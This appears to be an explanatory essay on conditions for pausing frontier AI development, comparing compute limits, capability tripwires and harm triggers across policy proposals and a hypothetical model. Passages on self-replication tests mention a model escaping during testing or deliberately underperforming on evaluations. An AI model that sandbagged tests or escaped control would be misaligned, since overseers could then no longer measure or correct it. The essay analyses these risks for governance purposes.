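# Trigger conditions for pausing AI development: compute, capability and harm

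## What a conditional pause is and what a trigger consists of

A conditional pause is a rule that halts specified AI development once a stated condition holds, until the developer satisfies a stated release condition. An unconditional pause starts on a set date, whether or not anyone has found danger or harm. Supporters of either kind mostly fear that AI systems could help someone cause mass harm, or slip out of human control, before anyone knows how to prevent it. People who agree that development should stop under some circumstances must still specify which ones. The usual candidates are the size of a model, what it can do in tests, and harm that has already happened.

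The models at issue are frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, for example whether it can help with a cyberattack or run for long stretches without human help. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, and a near miss is one in which it could have but did not.

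### The five parts of a trigger

In the narrow sense a trigger is an indicator plus a threshold. Those two alone would not stop anybody, so it is more useful to take a trigger as having five parts:

1. The indicator: what someone measures, such as training compute, a score on an evaluation, or the damage from an incident.
2. The threshold: the value of the indicator at which the pause begins.
3. The decider: the company, auditor, regulator or court that rules on whether the indicator has crossed the threshold.
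4. What stops: training, release to customers, use inside the company, or something narrower.
5. The release condition: what the developer must show, or how long it must wait, before the work may resume.

The best-known pause proposal left several of these unspecified. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. It was clear that training should stop, but "powerful" could mean compute, test scores or something else, so a company that wanted to comply would have had to guess which of its training runs counted. The letter did not say who would decide, though it asked that the pause be verifiable and that governments step in if the labs did not act. The pause would end mainly after a set time, which labs and outside experts would, it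 was hoped, use to write shared safety protocols. It was unconditional, since it was to start immediately rather than after a finding of danger.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) describes a much narrower rule. It applies to checkpoints, the saved copies of a model that a developer makes during and after training. When a checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model to complete the required wait, the developer sends an auditor a short fingerprint of its exact weights. Staff may then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until X days have passed. A legislature sets X, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90, and the auditor can let a named checkpoint through early to deal with an emergency. Training continues throughout. The rule has all five parts, and most of the difficulty is in deciding how to measure "substantially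 more capable".

Release conditions tend to get less thought than the rest. Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, separates "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which means approving further steps once they are safe enough. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, expects green-lighting to be harder between countries, because a shared institution could hardly approve a model without seeing algorithms that its developer wants to keep secret.

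### The 2023 ladder of options

Six months after the open letter, the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, held a debate on whether to push for a pause. The organiser, introducing *AI Pause Debate Week*, thought the letter unlikely to succeed in pausing anything but credited it with drawing attention to slowing AI as a strategy. Among the posts that the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* collects is one by a researcher at a major AI lab, writing under a pseudonym, who set out a ladder of options:

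- Full speed: companies scale up as fast as they can and test for safety only where testing does not get in the way.
- Iterative deployment: companies release systems, watch for harm, fix what goes wrong and keep the ability to withdraw a release.
- Conditional pause: regulation stops capability improvement when a model reaches a threshold of risk on fairly standard evaluations, with some room for error. Work resumes once the developer has given enough evidence that the risk will not arise.
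- Unconditional temporary pause: the law bans models above a compute threshold from the outset and lowers the threshold every year, because better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep reducing what a dangerous model costs to build. The researcher put the reduction at about 3.3-fold a year, on estimates from 2023.
- Unconditional permanent pause: the law bans all progress towards human-level AI, including new architectures, new training methods and better chips.

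The researcher's example of a conditional pause uses tests of whether a model can copy itself and keep itself running, like those that ARC Evals (a testing group now called METR) was developing. A company might have to pause when its model could do 80% of the necessary subtasks with 80% reliability.

The researcher ranked full speed worst and a conditional pause well above iterative deployment. The researcher considered an unconditional temporary pause clearly worse than a conditional one, and perhaps no better than iterative deployment. A permanent ban would have ranked best if it also covered research or allowed one closely monitored government project, but the researcher set it aside as unrealistic. The researcher therefore argued for conditional pauses as the best achievable option.

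Much of the case for a conditional pause concerns what people can learn before it begins. A later pause gives safety researchers more powerful models to study and gives companies experience with real deployments, where they can observe misuse instead of speculating about it. The researcher also thought, with less confidence, that a later pause would last longer, since stronger models should produce clearer evidence of danger and therefore more political will. This comparison has to assume the same initial level of public worry, because a public worried enough to have stopped everything at GPT-4 would support a long pause for that reason alone. A conditional rule is also easier to put in place because nobody has to give up anything they are already doing.

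The researcher took two objections seriously. One is overhang, where compute and research accumulate unused during a pause and can make progress faster afterwards. The other is racing, where less careful developers catch up while the careful ones wait. Both objections also apply to unconditional pauses, probably more strongly, because in 2023 companies still had a lot of room to increase their spending.

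An unconditional pause also has real advantages, which the researcher granted. It is simpler to explain, which matters a lot if a campaigner gets about five words of the public's attention. It is simpler to implement, although governments routinely enforce more complicated rules. It is also harder to game because it has fewer parts. On gaming, the researcher replied that the leading companies of the day cared at least somewhat about safety and would not cheat in the short term. This seems to me the weakest step in the argument, because a law also has to bind whichever companies lead in later years.

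An unconditional pause also carries less risk of stopping too late, since nobody has to recognise the dangerous moment. The researcher proposed to deal with this risk by setting the threshold for a conditional pause low, for instance at passing 10 of the 12 tasks in the ARC Evals suite. The pause would then fail only if a model escaped during training or testing, or deliberately underperformed on the tests, before it could pass 10 tasks, and the researcher thought the chance of that negligible. One commenter, who defended a blanket ban on very large models, replied that nobody could state a clear criterion for too much risk, so a crude cutoff was needed until regulators existed. The researcher answered that "beyond GPT-4" is also a criterion for too much risk, but one less closely tied to danger.

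That disagreement continued three years later. Alek Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises rules under which a company must halt if auditors find its argument for a model's safety unconvincing. Westover compares them to driving towards a cliff with a plan to brake near the edge: even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes work more slowly than expected. Lowering the threshold helps, but it also makes the rule more like the blanket cap it was meant to improve on. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, doubts that conditions always make agreement easier. Irving discusses pauses that depend on how rival companies respond, and argues that companies rarely act on such ambiguous evidence. The same problem would affect any indicator that takes a lot of judgement to interpret.

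The researcher's most general claim was a prediction that political opposition to a pause condition should fall as the condition becomes less restrictive and more obviously tied to harm. The reasoning was that almost everyone can accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system, so the disagreement is about when a system counts as plausibly dangerous. By late 2026, enough proposals had drawn real supporters and opponents to test this prediction. The two factors don't always change together, however. A very high compute limit restricts almost nobody but has no visible link to harm, while a rule that shuts down a whole company after one fatal incident is severe but obviously linked to harm.

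### From the open letter to "pacing"

By the end of the 2023 debate, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had adopted a policy that the pseudonymous researcher counted as a conditional pause. Such policies consist of if-then commitments, in which a company promises that if tests show a model has a certain dangerous capability, it will have certain safeguards in place or stop. Holden Karnofsky, who had spent months helping to get such policies adopted, wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that transformative AI could come soon and that the world was not prepared. He also disclosed there that he was married to Anthropic's president. In the same month, Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* described a related idea, the "surgical pause", in which the leading lab waits for the right moment and then uses its lead over its rivals to work on safety. In principle, one company could do that without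 any agreement.

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence, which has gathered more than 134,000 signatures. The prohibition has no trigger, but it does have a release condition. It would lift only with broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support.

"Pacing" means deliberately slowing frontier progress without necessarily halting it. Jasmine Wang coined the term while at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter that she, Korbak and Balesni wrote after the company fired them. The term became widely known in July 2026, when 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but did not specify when to use them. Dean W. Ball, a signatory quoted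 in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than that summer's.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable. In the same passage, he promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. This is a conditional pause of a sort, but the company itself decides when to stop, and there is no indicator that an outsider could check. Eli Lifland (2026) replied a day later, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible to buy time for a deal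 with China. Development would resume, as slowly as the race allowed, only if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to continue. This release condition depends on a foreign government's conduct and has little to do with any model.

### Sorting the pacing proposals

Pacing rules can be sorted by when they apply or by what they limit. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) sorts them by when they apply. Unconditional pacing applies one restriction at a constant strength, such as a fixed cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. Conditional pacing applies only while some condition holds, such as a bad risk assessment or a capability above a threshold, so one company may have to slow down while another does not, or the same company may slow down one week and speed up the next. Quasi-conditional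 pacing falls between the two, with someone adjusting the strength in response to events without having written down the criteria beforehand.

*How to pace the US frontier*, which Lifland's AI Futures Project published shortly after the July letter, describes measures that range from unconditional to fully conditional. A temporary halt to all capability improvement needs no finding of danger. Minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research could start out fixed, with the government adjusting them as it measures how fast capabilities rise. A ceiling on risk, such as less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, would be conditional from the start and would depend on the judgement of outside risk assessors.

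Lifland also points out that a rule about safeguards needs to be backed by a limit on inputs. For example, if a company has not installed the required monitoring, the regulator has to be able to stop its training runs and check that none are happening in an undisclosed data centre.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Anton Leicht sorts pacing rules into three types by what they limit. Input limits reduce the resources that go into AI development, above all compute. Safety gates require a developer to meet a safety standard before going further. Speed limits cap how much progress is allowed at a time. Leicht thinks lasting pacing would need all three in sequence.

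Input limits correspond to compute triggers, but not all of them are conditional. If nobody may train above a certain amount of compute, the rule is an unconditional cap, and the 2023 ladder classifies it as one. The rule is conditional if crossing the threshold starts a pause that the developer can end by showing the model to be safe, in which case compute serves as a proxy for danger. Safety gates correspond most closely to capability triggers, since a test result starts the pause and evidence of safety ends it. Speed limits also concern capability, but they restrict how much it rises over a period, and in practice they may take the form of a fixed waiting time. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic's own version is a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help to improve the next one, and that Amodei proposes a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days.

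Neither scheme has a separate category for harm. Lifland's examples of conditions are risk assessments and capability thresholds, both of which can give warning before anything goes wrong. An incident fits better as an event that would prompt a quasi-conditional adjustment. Leicht expects incidents to matter because they may frighten politicians into acting, and worries that without a prepared mechanism politicians will choose a blunt measure, such as shutting down a lab or two. A harm trigger would specify in advance which incidents count and what follows from them. The most similar option on the 2023 ladder is iterative deployment, which also depends on harm appearing first but does not require anyone to stop building.

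### One model under three triggers

We can compare three possible rules, each in force on its own, by applying them to a hypothetical model called Heron. In January, Heron's developer files a plan for a training run that would use twice the compute the first rule allows. The regulator reads the figure, and the compute trigger fires. Because Heron has not been trained yet, nobody knows whether it would be dangerous, and the developer has little evidence to support releasing it.

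Under the capability rule, training goes ahead and ends in June. In July, testers give Heron 12 tasks that involve copying itself and running without human help. The threshold is 10 passes, and Heron passes 7. In August, they try again with better tools and more attempts per task (called elicitation), and it passes 10. The capability trigger fires seven months after the compute trigger would have. By then, thieves could steal the model, and the developer's engineers have spent the summer using it to write code for its successor. But the developer now has a trained model to examine, so it can start on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for a given use.

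Under the harm rule, Heron goes on sale in September. In November criminals use it to break into a hospital's network, and patients die. Investigators take until February to establish that the criminals could not have done this without Heron. The harm trigger fires only then, thirteen months after the compute trigger would have.

That spring the developer trains a smaller model with better algorithms, using half the compute that the first rule allows. The model passes 11 of the 12 tasks. This sets off the capability trigger as soon as the testers report the score, but not the compute trigger.

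## Triggers based on model size or computing power

Under a compute trigger, the developer works out how much computation a planned training run will take and reports the figure to a regulator, who refuses permission if it is above the limit.

### From a planned run to a refusal

For most language models, the estimate is a single multiplication:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

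Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments that make up its training text. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, which makes six. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 70B from 2024, therefore needs

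6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The developer then declares the run, and the regulator can compare the declaration with the hardware. Hardware is usually counted in H100s, graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia designed for AI work. In a large training run, one H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so 10,000 of them would finish this run in 18 days. If the developer has reserved the same chips for two months, the regulator has good reason to ask how the developer will use them for the other six weeks.

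Once training starts, somebody has to check that it matches the declaration. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven rely on inspectors at the data centre, and four require an authority to approve training in advance. Other checks include tamper-proof cameras, devices that measure power use and network traffic, and rerunning parts of the declared work to see whether the results match. Since a run uses its compute gradually, inspectors can halt it partway if it is heading past its declared total. As a last resort, they can cut the power to the whole building.

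### One model under five limits

Whether the 70-billion-parameter model could go ahead depends on whose limit applies. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter used the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" but gave no figure. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants an international halt to frontier training, turned that phrase into limits on both model size and compute.

The EU's AI Act uses the same compute figure as PauseAI for a much milder purpose. Under Article 51, a model above the threshold is presumed to have high-impact capabilities (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025). Its developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, but may continue training and selling it.

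*Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, gives an example of a pause at a much higher level. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a full draft treaty with the lowest limits.

| Text | Limit | Effect above the limit | The 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP model |
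|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | "More powerful than GPT-4" | No training for at least six months | Probably allowed |
| PauseAI | 10^12 parameters or 10^25 FLOP | No training unless safety can be guaranteed | Allowed |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Extra duties | Allowed, without the extra duties |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 FLOP, then 10^27 FLOP | Registration, then no training | Allowed, without registration |
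| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP, then 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring, then no training | Forbidden |

The first answer is "probably" because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the compute in the example.

A model can exceed one of PauseAI's two limits but not the other. The Chinese company Moonshot built Kimi K2 in 2025 with just over a trillion parameters, but the model uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, and the compute formula counts only those. With 15.5 trillion training tokens, the total is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Kimi K2 is slightly over the size limit and well under the compute limit. Most proposals have dropped parameter counts. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that earlier researchers preferred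 training compute because it is easier to monitor.

### The draft international agreement

Scher and colleagues chose limits that err on the side of stopping too early, because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities and they think a limit that is too high could be disastrous. A ban above 10^24 FLOP would rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using existing models, but the draft forbids training them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

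To make the ban verifiable, the agreement prohibits any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the rate given above, the owner of an unmonitored cluster of that size could break the approval rule by reaching 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, but could hardly break the outright ban, because reaching 10^24 FLOP would take about five years.

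Scher and colleagues propose an unconditional ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP and case-by-case approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. They considered waiting for clearer evidence but rejected it because, once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control every computer that could run it as well as the much smaller number that could train it. The restrictions might last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting them include a years-long record of success in alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

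The United States and China would need to lead the agreement. If only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, according to the draft's estimate. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist, and propose starting with transparency measures and working up to the full agreement.

### Why compute makes a convenient indicator

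The main attraction of a compute trigger is that a regulator can know the size of a training run before there is a model to steal or use, as in the Heron example.

Compute is also easy to measure. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, says inspectors can measure operations per second, memory and the connections between devices, and notes that few companies have enough hardware to matter. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of those chips, and three firms make the fast memory they need. Governments could therefore count chips as they leave the factory.

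Compute totals therefore leave relatively little room for dispute. Two experts may disagree about whether a model could help someone make a weapon, but given the same logs they should calculate nearly the same FLOP total. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, choose compute over capability tests partly for this objectivity. Their other reason is that tests cover only dangers somebody has thought of, whereas a compute limit also covers unforeseen ones. This breadth also makes compute a crude indicator, since the limit applies to large models that are harmless.

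The 2025 review of treaty proposals found disagreement over whether a model's compute total should include only the initial training, or also later improvements and the compute used to run the model. This question matters more every year, as developers put more of their effort into the later stages.

### Why a fixed limit drifts away from danger

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose that the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls by half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3.2) each year. If the capability initially requires 10^25 FLOP, a limit set at that level would have to fall to 3.2 × 10^24 after one year, 10^24 after two, and 10^23 after four. The 70-billion-parameter model, which was initially legal, would exceed the limit within five months.

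That rate is near the low end of current estimates. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites figures from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A hundredfold reduction takes a little over four years at the 3-fold rate but about thirteen months at the 60-fold rate, less time than many legislatures need to amend a law.

Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, which equals about two years of average progress. A regulator who lowered the limit on a fixed schedule would fall about two years behind when a similar invention appeared.

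One remedy, suggested by Al Ramiah and colleagues, is for an expert panel to lower the limit whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than any earlier model. The European Commission can already change the AI Act's compute threshold without a full vote in parliament. But the panel would depend on the capability tests that a compute limit was supposed to make unnecessary, and Al Ramiah and colleagues ask for a substantial margin because those tests are imprecise. The panel would also react late, because it could measure a more efficient model only after someone had trained it.

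Efficiency is only one of the ways in which a model can become more dangerous without exceeding the limit. Pistillo and Villalobos identify several more:

- Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. It can add a great deal of skill for a small fraction of the original compute.
- In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one and picks up much of its ability cheaply.
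- Model expansion means adding parameters to a trained model and continuing from there, so that the developer does not pay for the early training again.
- Inference is the running of a finished model. A model that reasons for longer can often solve harder problems, while its training total stays the same.

Counting compute more carefully closes part of the gap. Under the rules in *Keep the Future Human*, a fine-tuned model inherits the compute of the original, and a distilled model counts both its own training and that of the larger model it learned from. Suppose a small model takes 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train and learns from one that took 2 × 10^25. Its total under these rules is 2.05 × 10^25, which exceeds PauseAI's limit, although its own training used only a twentieth of that limit. This works when one company owns both models, but a developer that trains on text from a rival's chatbot may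 have no way of knowing the rival's total. To address longer reasoning, the essay proposes a second limit of 10^20 operations per second for running a model.

These gaps are the main technical objection to compute triggers. California's governor made a similar point about small models when he vetoed an earlier state bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A compute limit catches the first developer to reach a capability by using a very large amount of compute, but it is much less likely to catch developers who reach it later with less.

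### How long governments could enforce a compute limit

*The Closing Window* considers whether governments that decide to restrain AI in the future will still be able to. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, assumes a regime like the one in the draft agreement and identifies 15 ways governments could lose the option. Five of them are almost impossible to reverse: somebody finds a more efficient algorithm, finds a new way of building AI, trains a dangerous model, releases one, or lets one run autonomously. Six others would be difficult to undo, including the spread of chips to places where governments cannot find them. The remaining four, such as a refusal by some countries to accept inspectors, are reversible.

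Barnett does not predict when enforcement would fail, and argues that people may be unable to recognise the point of no return when they reach it. To restrain AI for more than a few months, governments would probably have to restrict research into better algorithms as well as large training runs. Otherwise the compute needed to train a dangerous model would keep falling, and compute limits would become unworkable by the time a single consumer graphics card was enough.

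The case for acting before that point is that a trained model is easy to run and copy. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but running it takes only a few. The weights, which are the numbers that training produces, come to about one terabyte for the top openly released models and fit on an ordinary portable drive. If a country claims to have deleted a dangerous model, its rivals cannot verify that no copies remain.

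A developer might also split a large run among many small sites, each below the size that requires monitoring. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, reducing their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that such a run would produce. All of these measures would make the regime more intrusive, and a competent adversary might be able to disguise the traffic.

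Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that the search for hidden chips would be the first part of such a regime to fail as the limit fell. Chips in a monitored building stay monitored however low the limit goes, and new chips come from few enough factories to track. Hidden sites are harder to track because satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site a tenth of that size could exceed the draft agreement's 10^24 FLOP ban threshold in a month.

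In surveys based on public records and satellite images, Epoch AI located the facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. It searched only for large sites, and intelligence agencies with legal powers would surely find more. Still, hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner. If governments tracked all new chips, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. That search grows with every year of sales before tracking starts.

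### Limiting research compute instead of single runs

A limit on single training runs doesn't restrict small experiments. A company can run thousands of them, each far below the limit, and use the results to find more efficient algorithms that make the limit obsolete. Scher and colleagues would ban some kinds of research to prevent this. A newer proposal is an R&D compute cap, which limits the share or amount of a company's computing power used to make AI more capable.

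*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes starting with verified compute disclosures. An AI company would log every job on its chips, recording the user, chip type, hours, and the model or data involved. It would convert the hours into a common unit, such as H100-hours, because newer chips do more work in an hour. Staff and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. The company would publish the share of compute in each category, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the figures.

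In the example, a company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities research and 19% in serving customers. After the reallocation, research gets 19% and serving customers gets 51%, so most of the freed compute goes to paying users. The cap hurts the company less than a halt would, since it can still sell its existing products.

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by about a year. They use the term for a very rapid rise in capabilities once AI systems can do AI research themselves. They call the estimate rough and say they are not very confident in any particular detail of the proposal. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use it to set up something more durable, such as the MIRI agreement. The start date was only six weeks after publication, and a later start would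 presumably shorten the delay.

Unlike a FLOP limit, a percentage cap has the weakness of loosening as the company grows. Going from 64% to 15% divides research compute by slightly more than four. If the company then bought enough chips to quadruple its total compute, it would have almost as much research compute as before. A cap on the absolute amount would prevent this, but would be harder on fast-growing companies.

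Fixed caps on model size or computing power apply unconditionally and are the main alternative to conditional triggers. Lifland prefers limits on research over delays in training because better algorithms would accumulate during a delay, which is a form of overhang.

The obvious way to evade a cap is to label capabilities research as something else. Larsen and Dean want to count any work that makes AI more capable as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety, but they admit that the boundary is hard to define. A team that needs more compute has an incentive to describe its project as safety research, and may believe that it is. In the longer version on the proposal's own website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic procedure is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. Among the evasions that worry them most are misclassified research and research on computers outside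 the company's own accounts, neither of which requires an outright lie.

To counter this, they would have companies publish descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects outside capabilities research, in documents where false statements carry legal liability, such as financial reports. They think more thorough auditing could keep the error at around 6% even when a company is trying to cheat. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reports 15% could really be using 21%. That would weaken the cap considerably, but 21% would still be a large cut from 64%.

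### California's SB 27

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is a bill before the California legislature that would make such a cap law. State senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026, with the state's attorney general as a co-sponsor. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill and have advised another of its co-sponsors, but their paper *Analyzing SB 27* also lists its weaknesses in detail.

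The bill applies to a "very large frontier developer", meaning one that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, including compute and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. From 1 April 2027, such a developer could use only a certain percentage of its compute for frontier research and development. It would also have to wait a set period before using a new model to help build the next one. The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the wait blank, so nobody can yet calculate how much it would slow developers down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues hope for a slowdown of about a year, which they call quite optimistic.

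Lifland and colleagues worry most about the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The waiting period covers only models above it, so the 70-billion-parameter example would be exempt. If efficiency triples each year, a new model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would match one trained a year earlier with 2.7 × 10^25. A company could continue its research with new models just under the threshold, which might be better than the older, larger models the law would let it use. It might also avoid the $1 billion cap, which counts only spending on models above 10^25 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or rewriting the exemption.

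Enforcement is another weak point. The bill measures computing power in operations but lets each developer choose how to count them, so a developer can pick the method that gives the lowest research share. Independent verification of company reports would not begin until October 2028, eighteen months after the cap takes effect. A large developer could also leave the research to start-ups that use its models and get the results later. The maximum fine per violation per day is $1 million or an unspecified percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. That percentage would almost entirely determine how much the fine deters a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

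SB 27's fixed cap would apply without any finding of danger, but another part of the bill resembles a conditional trigger. From July 2027, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could restrict the rate of AI progress further or require a minimum share of compute for safety. In *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill, Mowshowitz (2026) reads these powers as extending to absolute limits on capability. The office would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

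White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* reports that the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. That leaves lawmakers less than three months to fill in the blanks and pass the bill before the cap is due to start.

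## Triggers based on dangerous capabilities

A capability trigger fires when a trained model does too well on tests of something dangerous, however much compute went into it. Building one takes six steps:

1. Name a threat, such as an epidemic that someone starts on purpose.
2. Work out what a model would have to be able to do to make that threat much more likely.
3. Design tests that stand in for this ability, because nobody can safely test the real thing.
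4. Set a pass mark.
5. Run the tests at stated intervals. In 2024, for example, Anthropic chose a fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of improvements after training.
6. If a model reaches the mark before the required safeguards are ready, stop until they are.

Whether a developer must pause depends on its safeguards as well as its model's score on capability tests. A developer that has adequate safeguards ready in time can cross every threshold without pausing, which makes such a rule much easier to accept than a ban on large training runs.

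### From a threat to a tripwire

A tripwire capability is the ability named in the "if" half of an if-then commitment. By late 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published tripwires but explained little about how they chose them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, tried to supply the missing reasoning.

Karnofsky starts from a plausible way for a model to harm society if its developer released it widely without protection. There must be a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion, and the harm must stay large after people have reacted. Fraud doesn't qualify, because banks would notice the first cases and spend more on detection, probably using the same AI, before the losses became enormous.

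Karnofsky also leaves out dangers that a developer could remove quickly and cheaply, since the developer can act once the danger seems possible. Tripwires are for cases where the safeguards take a long time to prepare, such as protecting model weights from well-funded thieves. The capability should also be one that could appear fairly soon, and its description should be specific enough to design a test from.

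Karnofsky's list has six capabilities. The first two are advising a non-expert on how to make and release a chemical or biological weapon, and helping a state programme of moderate means to deploy far more damaging ones. The next two are dramatically improving such a state's cyberattack operations, and dramatically speeding up the discovery or use of valuable new software vulnerabilities. The fifth is making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective, measured for example in votes changed per dollar. The last is automating or dramatically accelerating AI research, which Karnofsky chose partly as a stand-in for automated research in other fields.

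Four of the six tripwires use the word "dramatically", which nobody could enforce as it stands. Karnofsky therefore pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest test of the relevant ability that someone could in principle run within about a year.

### A worked example: helping a novice make a weapon

The limit eval for the first tripwire has the model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. This is slow and expensive, so developers want cheaper tests. Karnofsky suggests testing any skill the model would need to pass the full test. A model that cannot answer textbook questions about pathogens could hardly guide an amateur through months of laboratory work, so a low score is good evidence of safety, but a high score is much weaker evidence of danger. Most of the companies' 2024 tests were of this easy kind, and they were reassuring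 only because the models did badly.

Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier, adopts this tripwire. In April a partly trained version fails the textbook questions, and training continues. In July the finished model answers nearly all of them, so the developer pays for the full test. The developer gives 40 science graduates with no laboratory experience a harmless procedure of suitable difficulty. Half work with Heron and half with only the internet. The developer has set the threshold in advance at six successes in the Heron group. Eight people succeed with Heron and one without it, so the trigger fires.

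The developer can sell Heron once two safeguards are ready: filters that block weapons advice even when users try to trick the model into giving it (jailbreaking), and enough security to keep criminals from stealing the weights. If testers can still jailbreak Heron, the release has to wait. If thieves could easily copy the weights, delaying the release does not help much, because the weights have been at risk since training produced them. The developer would then have to stop training similar models until its security improved.

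Heron's eight successes in a controlled test do not prove that it would help real criminals. But no harder practical test remains, and Karnofsky argues that the developer should act on the strong possibility that the model has the ability.

### An early trigger with numbers

The self-copying test from the 2023 forum debate had a more precise threshold of 80% reliability on 80% of the subtasks. In a suite of 12 tasks with ten attempts at each, a model would meet it by succeeding at least eight times on each of at least ten tasks.

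A trigger set at 80% reliability on individual tasks could fire while most escape attempts would still fail. If an escape required ten such tasks in a row, with no second attempts, the model would complete all ten about 11% of the time (0.8^10). A model that noticed its mistakes and tried again would succeed more often, so the safety margin is smaller than this calculation suggests.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, used a similar ability as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company changed it to a "checkpoint", which prompts further testing and faster preparation but does not automatically require anything more. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had concluded that the level of ability it first considered did not call for the next set of safeguards. That may well be right, but it means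 that one of the first capability triggers in a company policy stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards before any model had reached it.

### What a shared trigger adds

*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that when one company's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the other companies should pause too. A shared trigger is one answer to the racing objection, since a careful company would no longer have to pause alone.

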